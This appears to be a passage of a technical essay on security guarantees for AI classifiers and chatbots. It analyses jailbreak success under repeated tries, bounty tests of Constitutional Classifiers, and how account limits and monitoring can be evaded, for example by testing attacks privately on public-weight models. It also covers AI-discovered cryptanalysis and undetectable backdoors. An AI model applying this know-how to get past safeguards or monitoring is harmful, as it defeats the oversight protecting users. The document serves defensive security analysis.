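*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training is still robust in experiments, but scales poorly with model size, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't generalise to other kinds of attack. It finds that no defence yet scales, comes with a proof and works in practice against the attacks that matter for deployed systems that handle images and text.

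Almost nine years of attacks have left most of adversarial training's measured robustness intact, which is good evidence that PGD comes close to the best known attack under the ℓ∞ limit. There is also some evidence that adversarial training moves errors farther away, rather than only making them harder to find. Carlini, Katz and colleagues used an exhaustive verification method on small MNIST networks to find the closest error to each image, so no attacker, however powerful, could have found a closer one. Adversarial training increased the distance to that error by a factor of about four.

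This suggests that adversarial training has lasted because it removes errors near the original images, which also helps against unlimited attackers. It does little to hide the errors that remain. Even on the 2024 network, an attacker with no special insight can use a standard set of attacks to get wrong labels for about a quarter of the images. Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues broke most of the defences that depended on attackers failing to find existing errors.

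## Attackers who can try without limit

A random four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values. A computer that tests a billion codes a second could try them all in ten microseconds, so no hardness assumption could protect a PIN from someone who can keep guessing. A PIN protects a bank card because the bank blocks the card after about three wrong codes, so a thief has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing it.

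A 128-bit key doesn't need a limit on guesses, because nobody can make enough of them to have a realistic chance of finding it. The defences of AI systems are usually more like a PIN, which does need a limit. An attacker can often send a chatbot another message after each refusal, so a guarantee has to specify how many tries the attacker gets as well as how much computing power.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

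Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. So

Pr[at least one success in k tries] = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p, the chance that a single try succeeds, is 0.1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 tries and a 99.3% chance within 5,000. Halving p only doubles the number of tries needed for the same chance of success. If p is 2⁻¹²⁸, an attacker who makes as many tries as all Bitcoin miners make in a year has only about four chances in 100 billion of succeeding.

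A limit on guesses per target doesn't limit the attacker's total guesses. A thief with 3,333 stolen cards and three guesses at each has a 63% chance of opening at least one. So the bank can't promise that no thief will ever guess a PIN, even though it can promise each customer that a thief probably won't guess theirs.

The formula also shows that a test in which every attack fails is limited evidence of safety. If 10,000 attacks all fail, p could still be as high as 0.03%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made another 10,000 tries would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that 1,000 tries have less than a 1% chance of success, a tester needs about 300,000 failed attacks in a row, and those attacks have to be as good as the real attacker's.

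### Learning from refusals

The formula assumes that the attacker learns nothing from a failed try. This is false for a PIN, since a thief won't enter the same wrong code twice. Without repeats, 10,000 tries are certain to succeed, while independent guesses would succeed only 63% of the time. The thief would need far fewer tries if the keypad showed which digits were right. He could enter 0000, 1111 and so on up to 8888, and would know the whole code by the tenth try.

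A chatbot's refusal reveals less, but people can still learn from it. They can see which wording got a partial answer, keep that wording and change the rest. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) models this kind of learning. Each attempt has many components, and for each one a person either makes a new version or reuses the best version from their recent attempts. The attempts are independent if the person considers no earlier ones, but if they consider all of them, the attempts improve and each takes less time to prepare than the one before.

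Even slow learning reduces the number of tries an attacker needs. Suppose the chance of success starts at 0.1% and grows by a hundredth of its current value with each try. The attacker then reaches an even chance of success after about 210 tries, compared with 693 without learning. But people don't all improve steadily. In all three fields, very long runs of failures were more common than would be expected from either pure chance or steady learning. The study didn't cover attacks on AI systems, but it suggests that an average over many testers could hide a few who improve quickly.

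### Prompts of unequal difficulty

Independence can also fail across a set of prompts, because some prompts are much harder to get answered than others. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated attempts to get several leading models to answer 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, k, as the formula predicts. The average over all the prompts usually fell much more slowly, following a power law in k.

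Suppose the chance of success per try is spread evenly over the prompts from 0 to 1%, averaging 0.5%. After 1,000 tries at each prompt, about 10% of the prompts remain unanswered, and after 10,000 tries about 1%. If every prompt had a chance of exactly 0.5%, the figures would be 0.7% and practically zero. The difference comes from the hardest prompts, where the chance of success is close to zero.

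Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this is the general pattern. If the density of prompts with success chance p is close to C·pᵇ⁻¹ when p is small, then for large k

average share still unanswered ≈ C · Γ(b) · k⁻ᵇ

Here Γ(b) is a constant that depends only on b. Cutting the remaining share to a tenth takes ten times as many tries when b = 1 and a hundred times as many when b = ½. Under mild conditions, a power law in the average also implies this kind of tail. Llama 3 8B, a small model, had no such tail because every prompt succeeded within the number of tries allowed, and its average fell faster than any power law.

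The slow decline protects a chatbot less than it seems to. An average is the right measure in the security game for classifiers, where the challenger draws the input at random, but a chatbot's user chooses the question. Someone who wants any harmful answer can pick the easiest prompt, for which the chance that the chatbot keeps refusing falls exponentially with the number of tries. Only someone who needs a particular hard answer, or all the answers, has to use the prompts that rarely work. The success rates of those prompts are also hard to measure, because 10,000 tries can't distinguish a prompt with a one-in-a-million chance from one that never succeeds.

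### Guarantees that count queries

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) gives the attacker unlimited computing power but only q queries to the classifier. The attacker knows the learning algorithm, the distribution the examples come from and every correct label, but not which examples the classifier was trained on. If it knew those too, it could usually train an identical copy and would need no queries. After its queries, it must commit to a change for every possible input. The query complexity is the smallest q that lets some attacker cause half as many errors as full knowledge of the classifier would allow, for at least 99% of training sets.

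Their main tool is a counting argument. With two labels, q queries can produce at most 2^q different sequences of answers, so the attacker ends up with one of at most 2^q plans. If no single plan works on more than a share s of the classifiers that training might produce, all the plans together work on at most 2^q · s of them. To succeed 99% of the time, the attacker therefore needs

q ≥ log₂(0.99/s)

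If s is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, that means at least 100 queries. A classifier is safer by this measure if the boundary between its labels is hard to predict from knowledge of the task.

The clearest case is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Głuch and Urbanke use points on two parallel line segments, one for each label, and prove that the number of queries an attacker needs to cause a fixed share of the possible errors grows in proportion to the number of training examples. Each stretch of the boundary between the labels depends only on nearby examples, so the attacker has to explore it piece by piece. If the learner fitted a straight line to the same data, the attacker could locate the line with two short searches, regardless of the number of examples.

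They also study a simple neural network that squares its inputs and has to distinguish points on two spheres in d dimensions, one slightly larger than the other. The network's boundary is an ellipsoid, which can be described by about d² numbers, so roughly d² queries should be enough for an attack. For a simplified version of the network's errors, they prove that an attacker needs at least on the order of d queries. Extending this result to the network itself relies on conjectures. With d = 500, and leaving constants aside, the number of queries needed would be between 500 and 250,000.

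These numbers are small compared with the number of queries real attackers make. Another of Głuch and Urbanke's theorems covers learners whose errors are rare and unpredictable, so that no input near the data is much more likely than average to be mislabelled. If such a classifier errs on one input in a million but an unlimited attacker could fool it on half, the theorem guarantees that the attacker needs at least about 18 queries. Nasr and colleagues describe an automated attack on language models that makes 256,000. Głuch and Urbanke also describe a defence that adds randomness to any accurate classifier. To resist 1,000 queries on images made of 3,072 numbers, it would have to limit changes to about 1/55,000 of the distance between the classes, again leaving constants aside. They hope for a defence whose query complexity grows exponentially with d, which would work much like a long key,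 but nobody had one when they wrote.

An outside evaluator may be limited to queries too. In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) study when a certifier can estimate a classifier's adversarial risk from its answers alone. They start with classifiers that divide a plane along a straight line. If the allowed changes around an input form a diamond, the certifier only has to query the input and the four corners, because any line that crosses the diamond cuts off at least one corner. If the allowed changes form a disc, no finite number of queries is enough, because a line can always cut off a thin piece that contains none of the queried points.

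A small tolerance solves this problem. If the certifier may also count errors up to 1% beyond the disc's edge, it can query the corners of a polygon that fits between that edge and a circle 1% larger, and 23 corners are enough. Tolerance doesn't help with a classifier that gives one label to a single unknown point and the other label everywhere else, because that point, like the hidden flaw in the first section, can be anywhere the certifier hasn't queried.

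Ashtiani and colleagues also connect attacks with learning. They consider an attacker who can find an error near every vulnerable input, for every classifier in a family, using a fixed number of queries per input, all within the perturbation budget. They prove that, for many natural families, such an attacker would let a learner find a nearly robust classifier from not many more examples than ordinary learning needs, provided the family contains a perfectly robust one. So where robust learning needs far more data than that, no such attacker exists. This is a weak form of security because it rules out only a perfect attacker. An attacker who finds errors near half of the vulnerable inputs, or who also queries inputs outside the budget, may still succeed.

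### How long it takes people

No theorem of this kind covers a chatbot, so developers pay people to attack their systems and record how long it takes to break them. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, among the most thoroughly tested defences, are separate models that check a user's messages and the chatbot's answers and block harmful content. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. Their main purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field.

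*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a private bounty programme for an early version of the classifiers. The programme invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions across all their reports.

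Four reports contained answers to the hardest question, and more than 30 contained answers to the easiest. The version tested was too strict to be practical, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic then built a more practical version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions. Four participants got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

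*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four later systems. The paper counts an attack as a serious flaw if it gets a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| System | Queries by testers | Serious flaws | Flaws per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
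| One check of question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Cheap check first, stronger check if suspicious | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Production version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

The production version achieves this without the early prototype's strictness, refusing only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The evidence that it is safer than the first system in the table is only suggestive. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 flaws on average, but about 12% of the time they would produce one or none by chance. The bounty hunters also did not represent every attacker. None of them found a jailbreak that made the third system answer all the questions in detail, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

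The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, but it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute, says the time needed for a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. He attributes such gains to engineering work on safeguards, and reports that a model's general capability is a poor predictor of how well it resists attack.

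A 42-fold increase in six months is impressive, but in cryptography it would equal little more than five extra bits of key. The increase also hasn't continued at that pace everywhere. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for harmful cybersecurity requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. In February 2026, the institute also announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

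Other evaluators express resistance as a price. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models, which varies more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. But Penligent, a security company, reports from OpenAI's documentation that the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, some within hours. OpenAI says it dealt with those attacks before the release, which may explain part of the difference. FAR.AI's figure also covers only the attacks it ran, so a specialist with a new idea might pay much less.

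Hours and dollars measure how hard it is to succeed once. After that, a universal jailbreak takes almost no time or money to reuse, and its finder can share it until the developer notices and fixes the flaw, whereas a stolen PIN works for only one card.

### Limits on accounts

A company that runs its own model can limit each account's queries. As a rough illustration, suppose every query to the production version of Constitutional Classifiers had an independent 1 in 198,000 chance of exposing a serious flaw. An account limited to 1,000 queries would have a 0.5% chance of finding one, so an attacker would need about 137 accounts for an even chance. Those accounts would cost $1,370 at $10 each, or $137,000 if each required a verified identity that cost $1,000 to fake or borrow.

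Real attackers need fewer accounts because they learn. The tester who found the one serious flaw took 30 hours. At the programme's average pace of 114 queries an hour, that is about 3,400 queries, which would take four accounts.

Bans restrict attackers more than rate limits do, because failed attacks tend to set off the classifiers and ordinary use rarely does. But the formula for repeated tries also applies to honest users. If 0.05% of their messages are refused by mistake, a ban after one refusal would remove 39% of these users within 1,000 messages each. A ban after ten refusals would remove almost none of them if the mistakes were spread evenly, but Sharma and colleagues found more mistaken refusals on chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher would be at greater risk than most users. Allowing ten refusals per account also gives an attacker with many accounts a lot of feedback.

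The bank avoids this problem because it counts wrong codes against the card, whoever enters them, so a thief gains nothing by using a false name. The company behind a chatbot can't do the same, because all its users share one model, and locking it after three suspicious messages would let any user shut it down for everyone else. The company has to count tries against the attacker, so the guarantee depends on how hard it is to get another identity. That is an assumption about prices and enforcement rather than mathematics, and a new source of cheap accounts could suddenly make it false.

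Monitoring can reduce the dependence on identities. A company can look for similar attacks across many accounts, investigate them without telling the user, and fix a flaw before many people exploit it. This limits how long a successful attack remains useful, but it does not bound the chance of the first success. It works only if the monitoring detects the attack, and an attacker who has found a way past the classifiers may not look suspicious.

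None of these measures works once the weights are public. Anyone can download the model, run it without the surrounding classifiers, and try as often as their hardware allows, just as someone who could copy a bank card's chip might test all 10,000 codes without the bank noticing. Davies reports that models with public weights are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Głuch and Urbanke's guarantees no longer hold, because an attacker who has the classifier can find its boundary without making any queries.

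Public weights can also weaken the query limits on closed systems. An attack developed on one model sometimes works on another, so an attacker can test thousands of inputs privately on a public model and send only the most promising ones to the monitored service. The company then sees a handful of queries from a new account, well below any limit it could reasonably set.

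## AI systems that attack the hardness assumptions

A well-chosen signature scheme relies on the problem behind it staying hard, but not on a limit on accounts or guesses. An AI system remains a polynomial-time attacker however good it is at mathematics, but it may find a faster way to solve that problem, in which case the scheme would need larger keys or have to be abandoned. AI systems began producing results of this kind in 2026, and one of them ended a signature scheme's chances of becoming a US standard.

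### Attacks that exist and attacks that somebody knows

SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns any file into 256 bits. There are more possible files than outputs, so some different files must share an output, which is called a collision. As with the one-line program that prints a classifier's bad input, a short program that prints a collision exists, although nobody knows which one it is. The security game avoids this difficulty by fixing the attacker before drawing the model at random, but SHA-256 is a single fixed function, so it can't be drawn at random after the attacker is fixed. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway asked in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (2006) how a security proof could still rely on collisions being hard to find.

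Rogaway's answer was to state the theorem as an explicit reduction, a program that turns any attack on a protocol into a collision. The theorem doesn't rule out the existence of attacks, but anyone who knows one can run the reduction to produce a collision. The reduction of Garg and colleagues also has this form, because it builds a forger from any attacker who fools the classifier.

These guarantees depend on which attacks are known at the time. An AI system can discover an attack that was always possible but that nobody knew. The evidence for a hardness assumption is mostly a record of failed attempts to break it, and until recently people made all of those attempts. That record is weaker evidence once AI systems can search for attacks, until they have also tried and failed.

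### The missing symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. In May 2026, NIST advanced nine candidates to the third round of a competition for new signature standards, and HAWK was the only one based on lattices. It was fast, had signatures of just 555 bytes, and needed only whole-number arithmetic.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reports that the language model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK, which had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing fees. The researcher in charge was not a specialist in lattices and mostly gave practical advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the decisive idea as infeasible, but another found a way to use it.

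A HAWK public key describes the ordinary grid of whole-number points in 2n dimensions, where n is 512 or 1,024 in the versions meant for use. It gives only the lengths of a set of skewed vectors and the angles between them. The secret key gives the vectors' coordinates, which reveal the grid's perpendicular axes. The grid has a huge number of symmetries, such as swapping two axes, but it was difficult to find a useful one from the public key. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had proved that an attacker who knew such a symmetry could halve the scheme's bits of security.

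The new attack starts from a simple operation, τ, on the secret key B. Each entry of B is a list of n whole numbers, and τ changes the sign of every second number, so (3, 5, −2, 4) becomes (3, −5, −2, −4). Straznickas and Weis set out the attack in three steps in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*.

1. Let V = B⁻¹τ(B), which measures how the sign changes affect the key. V satisfies a set of linear equations whose coefficients all come from the public key. The whole-number solutions form a new lattice with n dimensions instead of 2n, and V is one of its shortest vectors.
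2. The new lattice is also close to an ordinary grid, so a known method can find its shortest vectors by searching at most n/2 + 1 dimensions at a time.
3. V supplies the symmetry that van Gent and Pulles needed. Their method then yields a key that signs messages as well as the original does.

HAWK's designers had published a small version, HAWK-256, as a target for attackers, much as Naor recommended for hardness assumptions. According to The Hacker News (2026), the released program takes an expected 3 hours and 42 minutes to recover a HAWK-256 key on a server with 96 processor cores. Anyone can check the result by signing a message with the recovered key and checking the signature with HAWK's official verification program.

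### What HAWK lost

Anthropic estimates that the work needed to recover a HAWK-256 key has fallen from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a loss of 26 bits of security. Straznickas and Weis put the old figure at 2⁶² by a common measure, which makes the loss 24 bits. If running time scales with these estimates, the old attack would have taken the same server between 7,000 and 28,000 years.

For the two larger versions, Straznickas and Weis estimate how many elementary logic operations, or gates, the attack would need. They give one figure based on a proven limit on the number of searches and a lower one based on the rules of thumb that lattice cryptographers normally use.

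| | Old estimate | New attack, proven number of searches | New attack, usual rules of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 2⁸¹ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | 2¹⁴⁷ |

The time for one search in β dimensions grows roughly as 2^(0.292β). For large keys, the old attack needed β close to n and the new one needs about half of that, so the time falls from about 2^(0.292n) to 2^(0.146n). Both are exponential, so there is still no known polynomial-time attack on HAWK, and an asymptotic security theorem would be the same before and after July 2026. But the concrete claim that HAWK-512 is at least as hard to break as AES-128 no longer holds. NIST estimates that trying every AES-128 key takes about 2¹⁴³ gates.

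The old figure of 2¹⁵⁰ measured the work required by the best known attack on HAWK-512, not a property of the scheme itself. A faster attack had been possible since the scheme was designed. Concrete figures also leave out the cost of finding an attack. The $100,000 was spent only once, and breaking the next HAWK-256 key takes only a few hours on a rented server.

Doubling n would restore the lost security but would remove HAWK's main attraction. HAWK-1024 signatures take 1,221 bytes, compared with 666 for the smaller version of Falcon, a lattice scheme that NIST had already picked for standardisation. The HAWK team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, saying the straightforward repairs would make it uncompetitive. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* page now lists HAWK as withdrawn.

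### Reduced ciphers and a benchmark

Cryptanalysts study versions of AES-128 with fewer than its ten rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has. The best attack on seven rounds, from 2013, stores a huge table of intermediate results and compares it with values calculated from the other end of the cipher. At one stage, the attacker has to guess a byte, which has 256 possible values.

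Mythos Preview constructed a fingerprint of the intermediate data that is the same whatever that byte's value, so the attacker doesn't have to guess the byte. The fingerprint takes extra work to compute, but Anthropic estimates that the attack, with further optimizations, runs 200 to 800 times faster. At first the model kept responding that nobody could improve on existing attacks on AES, and a researcher had to tell it several times to continue looking for something worth publishing.

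The attacker still needs the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice under one key, which would take over a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) points out that cryptanalysts usually rate such an attack by the time or the data it needs, whichever is larger, and by that measure the faster attack is no improvement. A variant that balances time and data takes 2^96.3 instead of 2⁹⁹, an improvement of less than three bits in 13 years. Full AES is unaffected.

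Progress was much larger on LEA, a less studied cipher that is an international standard for low-power devices. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages and 2⁸⁶ operations. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and finishes in under an hour on a desktop computer. The new attack doesn't break the full cipher, and Anthropic had not yet worked out exactly how many messages it needs or why it takes longer on some keys.

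Researchers at Anthropic and four universities also built CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks that measures how well language models attack ciphers and other cryptographic schemes. The Hacker News reports that five models each broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in the easier tier. In the harder tier, each broke between six and twelve schemes at full strength. The broken schemes included SpoC, an encryption design with a 128-bit key. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, two models independently found how to recover the whole key with just two queries. Another model found an error in the published security proof of KINDI, a public-key scheme, and turned it into a working attack. Koblitz and Menezes collected proofs with such errors by hand, but language models may soon find them faster than people can.

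### Which assumptions are most exposed

Both users of a cipher such as AES hold the same key, so its designers can scramble the data in almost any way that is easy to undo with the key, and add rounds until attacks stop working. Public-key designers have much less freedom because they need a problem that is easy for the holder of a secret and hard for everyone else. Such problems have a lot of mathematical structure, which an attacker may be able to use. Cryptographers have found only a few suitable families, and few specialists have studied the newer ones closely. This suggests that AI systems will do more damage to public-key assumptions than to well-established ciphers, although SpoC and LEA show that less examined designs of either kind can be weaker than they looked.

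A scheme's stated strength can also be far too high because nobody has tried the right attack. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in the United Arab Emirates, published a set of challenge keys based on error-correcting codes, labelled by how many bits of work a simple exhaustive search would take. When the contest closed in May 2024, the hardest key anyone had recovered was labelled 83 bits. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes an attack, discovered through experiments with AI, that recovers a key labelled 252 bits in just over six minutes on a laptop. The attack works only for certain unusual parameters, and it doesn't threaten Classic McEliece, the main encryption scheme of this type.

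Koblitz and Menezes warned that an obscure problem may stay unsolved because solving it brings little reward. When AI systems can produce a publishable result at a cost of $100,000, far more schemes become worth attacking, including the proprietary ciphers in industrial equipment that academics never looked at. People who find such attacks for profit or espionage have no reason to publish them, so the lack of published attacks on an obscure scheme is now weaker evidence that it is secure.

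Failed attacks by AI systems can also increase confidence in a hardness assumption. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, said in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the strongest AI models should be trying to break cryptography, because people come to trust a scheme when it survives such attempts. AI companies therefore have to publish their failures and how much effort they made, because otherwise nobody else can tell whether a scheme resisted a month of searching or was never tried.

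### Checking the attacks

The HAWK attack was easy to verify because it produces a working key. The AES attack can't be checked this way because it requires too much computation to run. The released code recovers complete keys only for a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key. For the real cipher, it measures components separately and projects the total. Mythos Preview found the method in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. People who check such claims may soon have far more than they can handle, and some of the claims will be wrong.

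Claims by human researchers need checking too. In June 2026, four cryptographers published a different attack on HAWK that they believed ran in polynomial time if four plausible but unproved statements about numbers were true. If the attack had worked, no practical increase in key length would have made HAWK secure. Saarinen programmed much of it in two days with the help of two language models. If the paper was right, the number of repetitions should grow about eightfold when n doubles. In his tests, the quantity that governs the number of repetitions grew about 360-fold between n = 8 and n = 16, and he traced the error to the fourth statement.

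One of the four, Cong Ling, wrote after the July announcement that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". That is generous, since most of the ingredients of the HAWK attack were already well known. But a second team reported another attack on HAWK found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so the ability isn't confined to one company's model. The second attack searches about 3n/4 dimensions instead of n/2.

### An attack that needs enormous keys

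On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four more papers on lattices, also based on work by a Claude model. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one describes a new quantum attack on the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024 for encryption and signatures. Researchers who had reviewed the paper told NPR that the attack would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), which is more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

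Unlike the HAWK attack, this one is faster than earlier methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. It is much slower at practical sizes, so it doesn't change the concrete security of ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers who assessed the work, concluded that if designers scaled the standards up in a certain way, security against quantum attackers would grow much more slowly than people had believed. That undermines one of the four grounds for confidence in a computational guarantee, the defender's ability to increase security by using a longer key. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the group expects others to improve the attack soon, but doesn't yet know whether improvements could make it feasible to break the actual standards.

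ML-KEM and ML-DSA, like HAWK, use structured lattices, whose descriptions follow a repeating pattern that keeps keys short. Anthropic said that the attack lowers its long-term confidence in such lattices and that the other three papers raise its confidence in unstructured ones. The compressing networks of Bogdanov and colleagues multiply their input by a random matrix that has no repeating pattern, so the attack doesn't obviously affect them.

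Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Wall Street Journal that nobody can test this attack by running it, because the machine it would run on doesn't exist (*Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*). Confidence in the result therefore has to come from reading the proof.

### Quantum computers as a different class of attacker

A quantum computer, unlike an AI system on ordinary hardware, may fall outside the class of ordinary polynomial-time programs. A theorem that no program in that class can break a system could therefore be true and still not protect the system against a quantum computer.

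In 1994, Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that factors numbers and computes discrete logarithms in polynomial time. A large enough quantum computer could use it to break RSA and every widely used scheme based on elliptic curves, including Ed25519 signatures. Longer keys would help little, because doubling the length of an RSA key multiplies the computation needed for the attack by only about eight, and multiplies the computation needed for signing by about the same factor. Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, estimated in 2025 that fewer than a million imperfect qubits could factor a 2048-bit RSA number within a week. Existing machines fall far short of that requirement, though it is vastly smaller than 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

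In the thought experiment where a model misbehaves when given the factors of RSA-2048, a quantum computer would let an attacker factor the number and trigger the behaviour. It would also let a tester do the same to find out what the model would do.

Ciphers and hash functions resist quantum attacks much better. Lov Grover's 1996 quantum search algorithm finds one key among N in about √N steps, so breaking AES-128 takes about 2⁶⁴ steps and breaking AES-256 takes about 2¹²⁸. Doubling the key length therefore compensates. Nobody has found a quantum algorithm that works as well on lattice problems as Shor's does on factoring. In August 2026, Daniel Simon claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which would have threatened lattice cryptography. Saarinen reports that three other researchers soon proved that the algorithm doesn't solve the problem.

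NIST plans to phase out RSA and elliptic curves from 2030, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* The review group advised against letting the November result slow this move, because quantum computers could break the older schemes with far fewer resources.

A guarantee built on signatures needs both a quantum-resistant scheme and a reduction that works when the attacker is a quantum computer. Some reductions run the attacker, return it to an earlier state and run it again. This can fail with a quantum attacker, because reading its output may disturb the state to be restored. The reduction of Garg and colleagues runs the attacker only once, and the forger holds the classifier's code and can answer every query, so the reduction should carry over to quantum attackers unchanged if the signature scheme resists them. The guarantee is still conditional,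 and it now rests on a problem that people have studied for less time than factoring.

### Replacing a broken signature scheme

If somebody discovers a fast way to forge signatures, an efficient attacker can fool the signature-checking classifier as easily as an unlimited attacker can. The underlying classifier was never robust, so the signature check was the only protection. In the earlier example, the risk rises from about 2% to at least 90%, and the forged signature doesn't trigger the alarm because it is valid.

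A partial failure like HAWK's does less harm. The 2% limit would remain, but the proof would support it only against attackers who can perform fewer than about 2¹⁰⁸ gate operations instead of 2¹⁵⁰, or 2⁸¹ by the less cautious estimate.

Replacing the signature scheme restores the guarantee for newly signed inputs, because the proof works with any secure scheme. The defender doesn't have to retrain the underlying classifier. A classifier that relies on adversarial training has no comparable part to replace.

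The new scheme's signature length still affects the gap between efficient and unlimited attackers. HAWK-512 would have suited the earlier example well because its signatures are 4,440 bits long, so an unlimited attacker would need at most 4,460 flips, under the 5,000 that the code tolerates. SLH-DSA, a NIST standard, relies only on hash functions rather than structured mathematical problems, but its shortest signatures are 62,848 bits long, and the encoded key would need more than 1.25 million bits to keep a gap. The protection against efficient attackers doesn't depend on this gap, so a defender who cares only about security can accept the longer signatures.

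The classifier can remain vulnerable during the switch to a new signature scheme. If cameras sign the images, every camera needs the new signing program, and an attacker can use forged old signatures until the classifier stops accepting them. Owners of archived photographs have to sign them again before the old scheme fails, because once forging is possible, an old signature no longer shows that a picture is genuine. The failure doesn't affect decisions the classifier has already made, whereas an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages today and read them if the encryption is broken later.

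A defender can require two signatures on every input, from schemes based on different mathematics, so that a forger has to break both. NPR quotes the review group's advice to use such combinations and to design systems in which one scheme "can be replaced quickly if the need arises".

A hard problem is much more difficult to replace when it is part of the model. In the networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, the lattice problem comes from the random matrix in the first layer. If someone solved it efficiently, the owner would have to build and train a different network, and downloaded copies of the old one would stay vulnerable.

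## When the defender's computing power is limited too

A problem that is hard for an attacker is also hard for a defender who lacks the secret that makes it easy. In the thought experiment with RSA-2048, the difficulty of factoring stops an attacker from triggering the bad behaviour, but also stops a tester from finding it. The signed-input classifier avoids this because checking a signature is quick. A defender is worse off when the attacker chooses the hard problem. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can hide behaviour in a model that no efficient auditor can detect. Ball and colleagues (2025) proved, also under cryptographic assumptions, that efficient filters can't always separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

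### Three games with two budgets

In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) limit the computing power of both sides and ask what each can achieve. The two sides, Alice and Bob, are circuits, each with a limited number of logic gates. Their task has two labels, and ε is the error rate that an honestly trained classifier can reach, say 1%.

In the watermark game, Alice trains a classifier with a hidden flaw and gives it to Bob with a batch of questions. To win, she needs Bob to get more than a fraction 2ε of the questions wrong and to be unable to tell them from natural ones. She also needs the questions to be answerable, with at most a fraction 2ε wrong, by someone who trained a separate classifier with her budget. The mistakes then identify a copy of Alice's classifier, so a company could use them to show that a rival had stolen its model.

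In the defence game, Bob trains the classifier, and Alice studies it before sending him questions. Bob wins if the classifier gets at most 7ε of them wrong or if he raises an alarm, but he may only rarely raise an alarm on natural questions.

In a transferable attack, which doesn't require a shared classifier, Alice sends questions that look natural, and every opponent within the computing budget gets more than a 2ε fraction of them wrong, however they trained.

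Głuch and colleagues prove that every two-label task that is learnable within the budget has at least one of the three. Leaving constants aside, the budgets are:

| | Alice's budget | Bob's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | S | √S / log S |
| Defence | √S / log S | S |
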